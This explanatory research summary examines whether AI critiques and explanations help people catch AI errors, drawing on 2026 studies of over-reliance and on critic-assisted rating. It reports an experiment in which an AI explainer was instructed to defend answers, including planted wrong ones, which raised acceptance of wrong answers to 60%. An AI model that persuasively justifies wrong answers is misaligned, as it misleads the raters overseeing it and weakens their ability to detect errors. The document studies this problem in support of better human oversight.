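Critiques might make people less likely to accept the AI's errors than suggested answers do, because a critique gives raters a reason to doubt rather than an answer to adopt. Recent experiments on related forms of help offer some evidence, though participants in these experiments did not see critiques of summaries.

An experiment by Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) comes closest to judging a summary. They asked 162 people to check answers, such as a study's main finding, that an AI had extracted from three articles about threatened animals. The researchers made 30% of the answers wrong. One group had the full article, another had three passages that a search program had selected, and the third had an AI explanation without the article. The third group was told that a different AI would explain whether it thought each answer was correct. In fact, the researchers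 had instructed that AI to justify the answers, though it sometimes objected to wrong ones anyway.

Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. The published accuracy and acceptance rates imply a large difference in how people treated right and wrong answers:

| Help | Overall accuracy | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
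| Full article | 85.7% | 91% | 26% | 46 |
| Three passages | 83.1% | 84% | 19% | 33 |
| AI explanation | 80.8% | 98% | 60% | 25 |

As in the study by Shi and colleagues, the averages were similar, but people did much worse when the AI was wrong. The gap was wider for lists and summaries than for simple facts such as a location. People did much better with passages than with explanations, which fits DeepMind's finding that evidence does less harm than conclusions. However, the experiment is a poor test of critiques because the explainer was told to defend every answer.

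*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) came closer to testing the effect of an objection. People judged AI answers to difficult science and mathematics problems, and half the answers were wrong. They were right 53.8% of the time when they saw only the answer, 58.3% when they also saw an argument for it, and 60.4% when they saw arguments for and against it. They accepted about 58% of wrong answers after reading only the argument in favour, but 47% after reading both.

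The result favours including an objection, but the 6.6-point gain over the answer alone has a standard error of about five points, because each group had only 25 people judging eight answers each. People who read the model's full reasoning also scored 60.4%, because they accepted more of the right answers. In DeepMind's experiment, arguments on both sides brought no detectable benefit.

Explanations sometimes help people catch an AI's errors. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. When they saw only the AI's answer, they agreed with 62.5% of its correct answers and overcame 27.5% of its mistakes. When they also saw an explanation, these figures rose to 89.2% and 47.5%, possibly because an LSAT question contains most of what a reader needs to check the argument. A critique that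 quotes a contradictory line from the source would have the same advantage.

Critiques may cause a different kind of over-reliance when the critic misses a serious flaw, because the rater may assume there is none and stop looking. In OpenAI's 2022 experiment, critiques partly replaced the raters' own searching, although raters with critiques found 45% of the planted flaws and raters without them found 27%. As an invented example, suppose the critic had pointed out half of those flaws, and raters with critiques found 75% of the ones it mentioned but only 15% of the others. The average would still be 45%, even though critiques had nearly halved detection of the flaws the critic missed. Experimenters therefore need to report results separately for flaws the critic did and did not mention.

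In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had several AI systems review them. The best system caught 71 errors, and the systems together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all places where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. The test did not count false alarms, and it had no human raters, so it cannot show whether people would have noticed the missing information.
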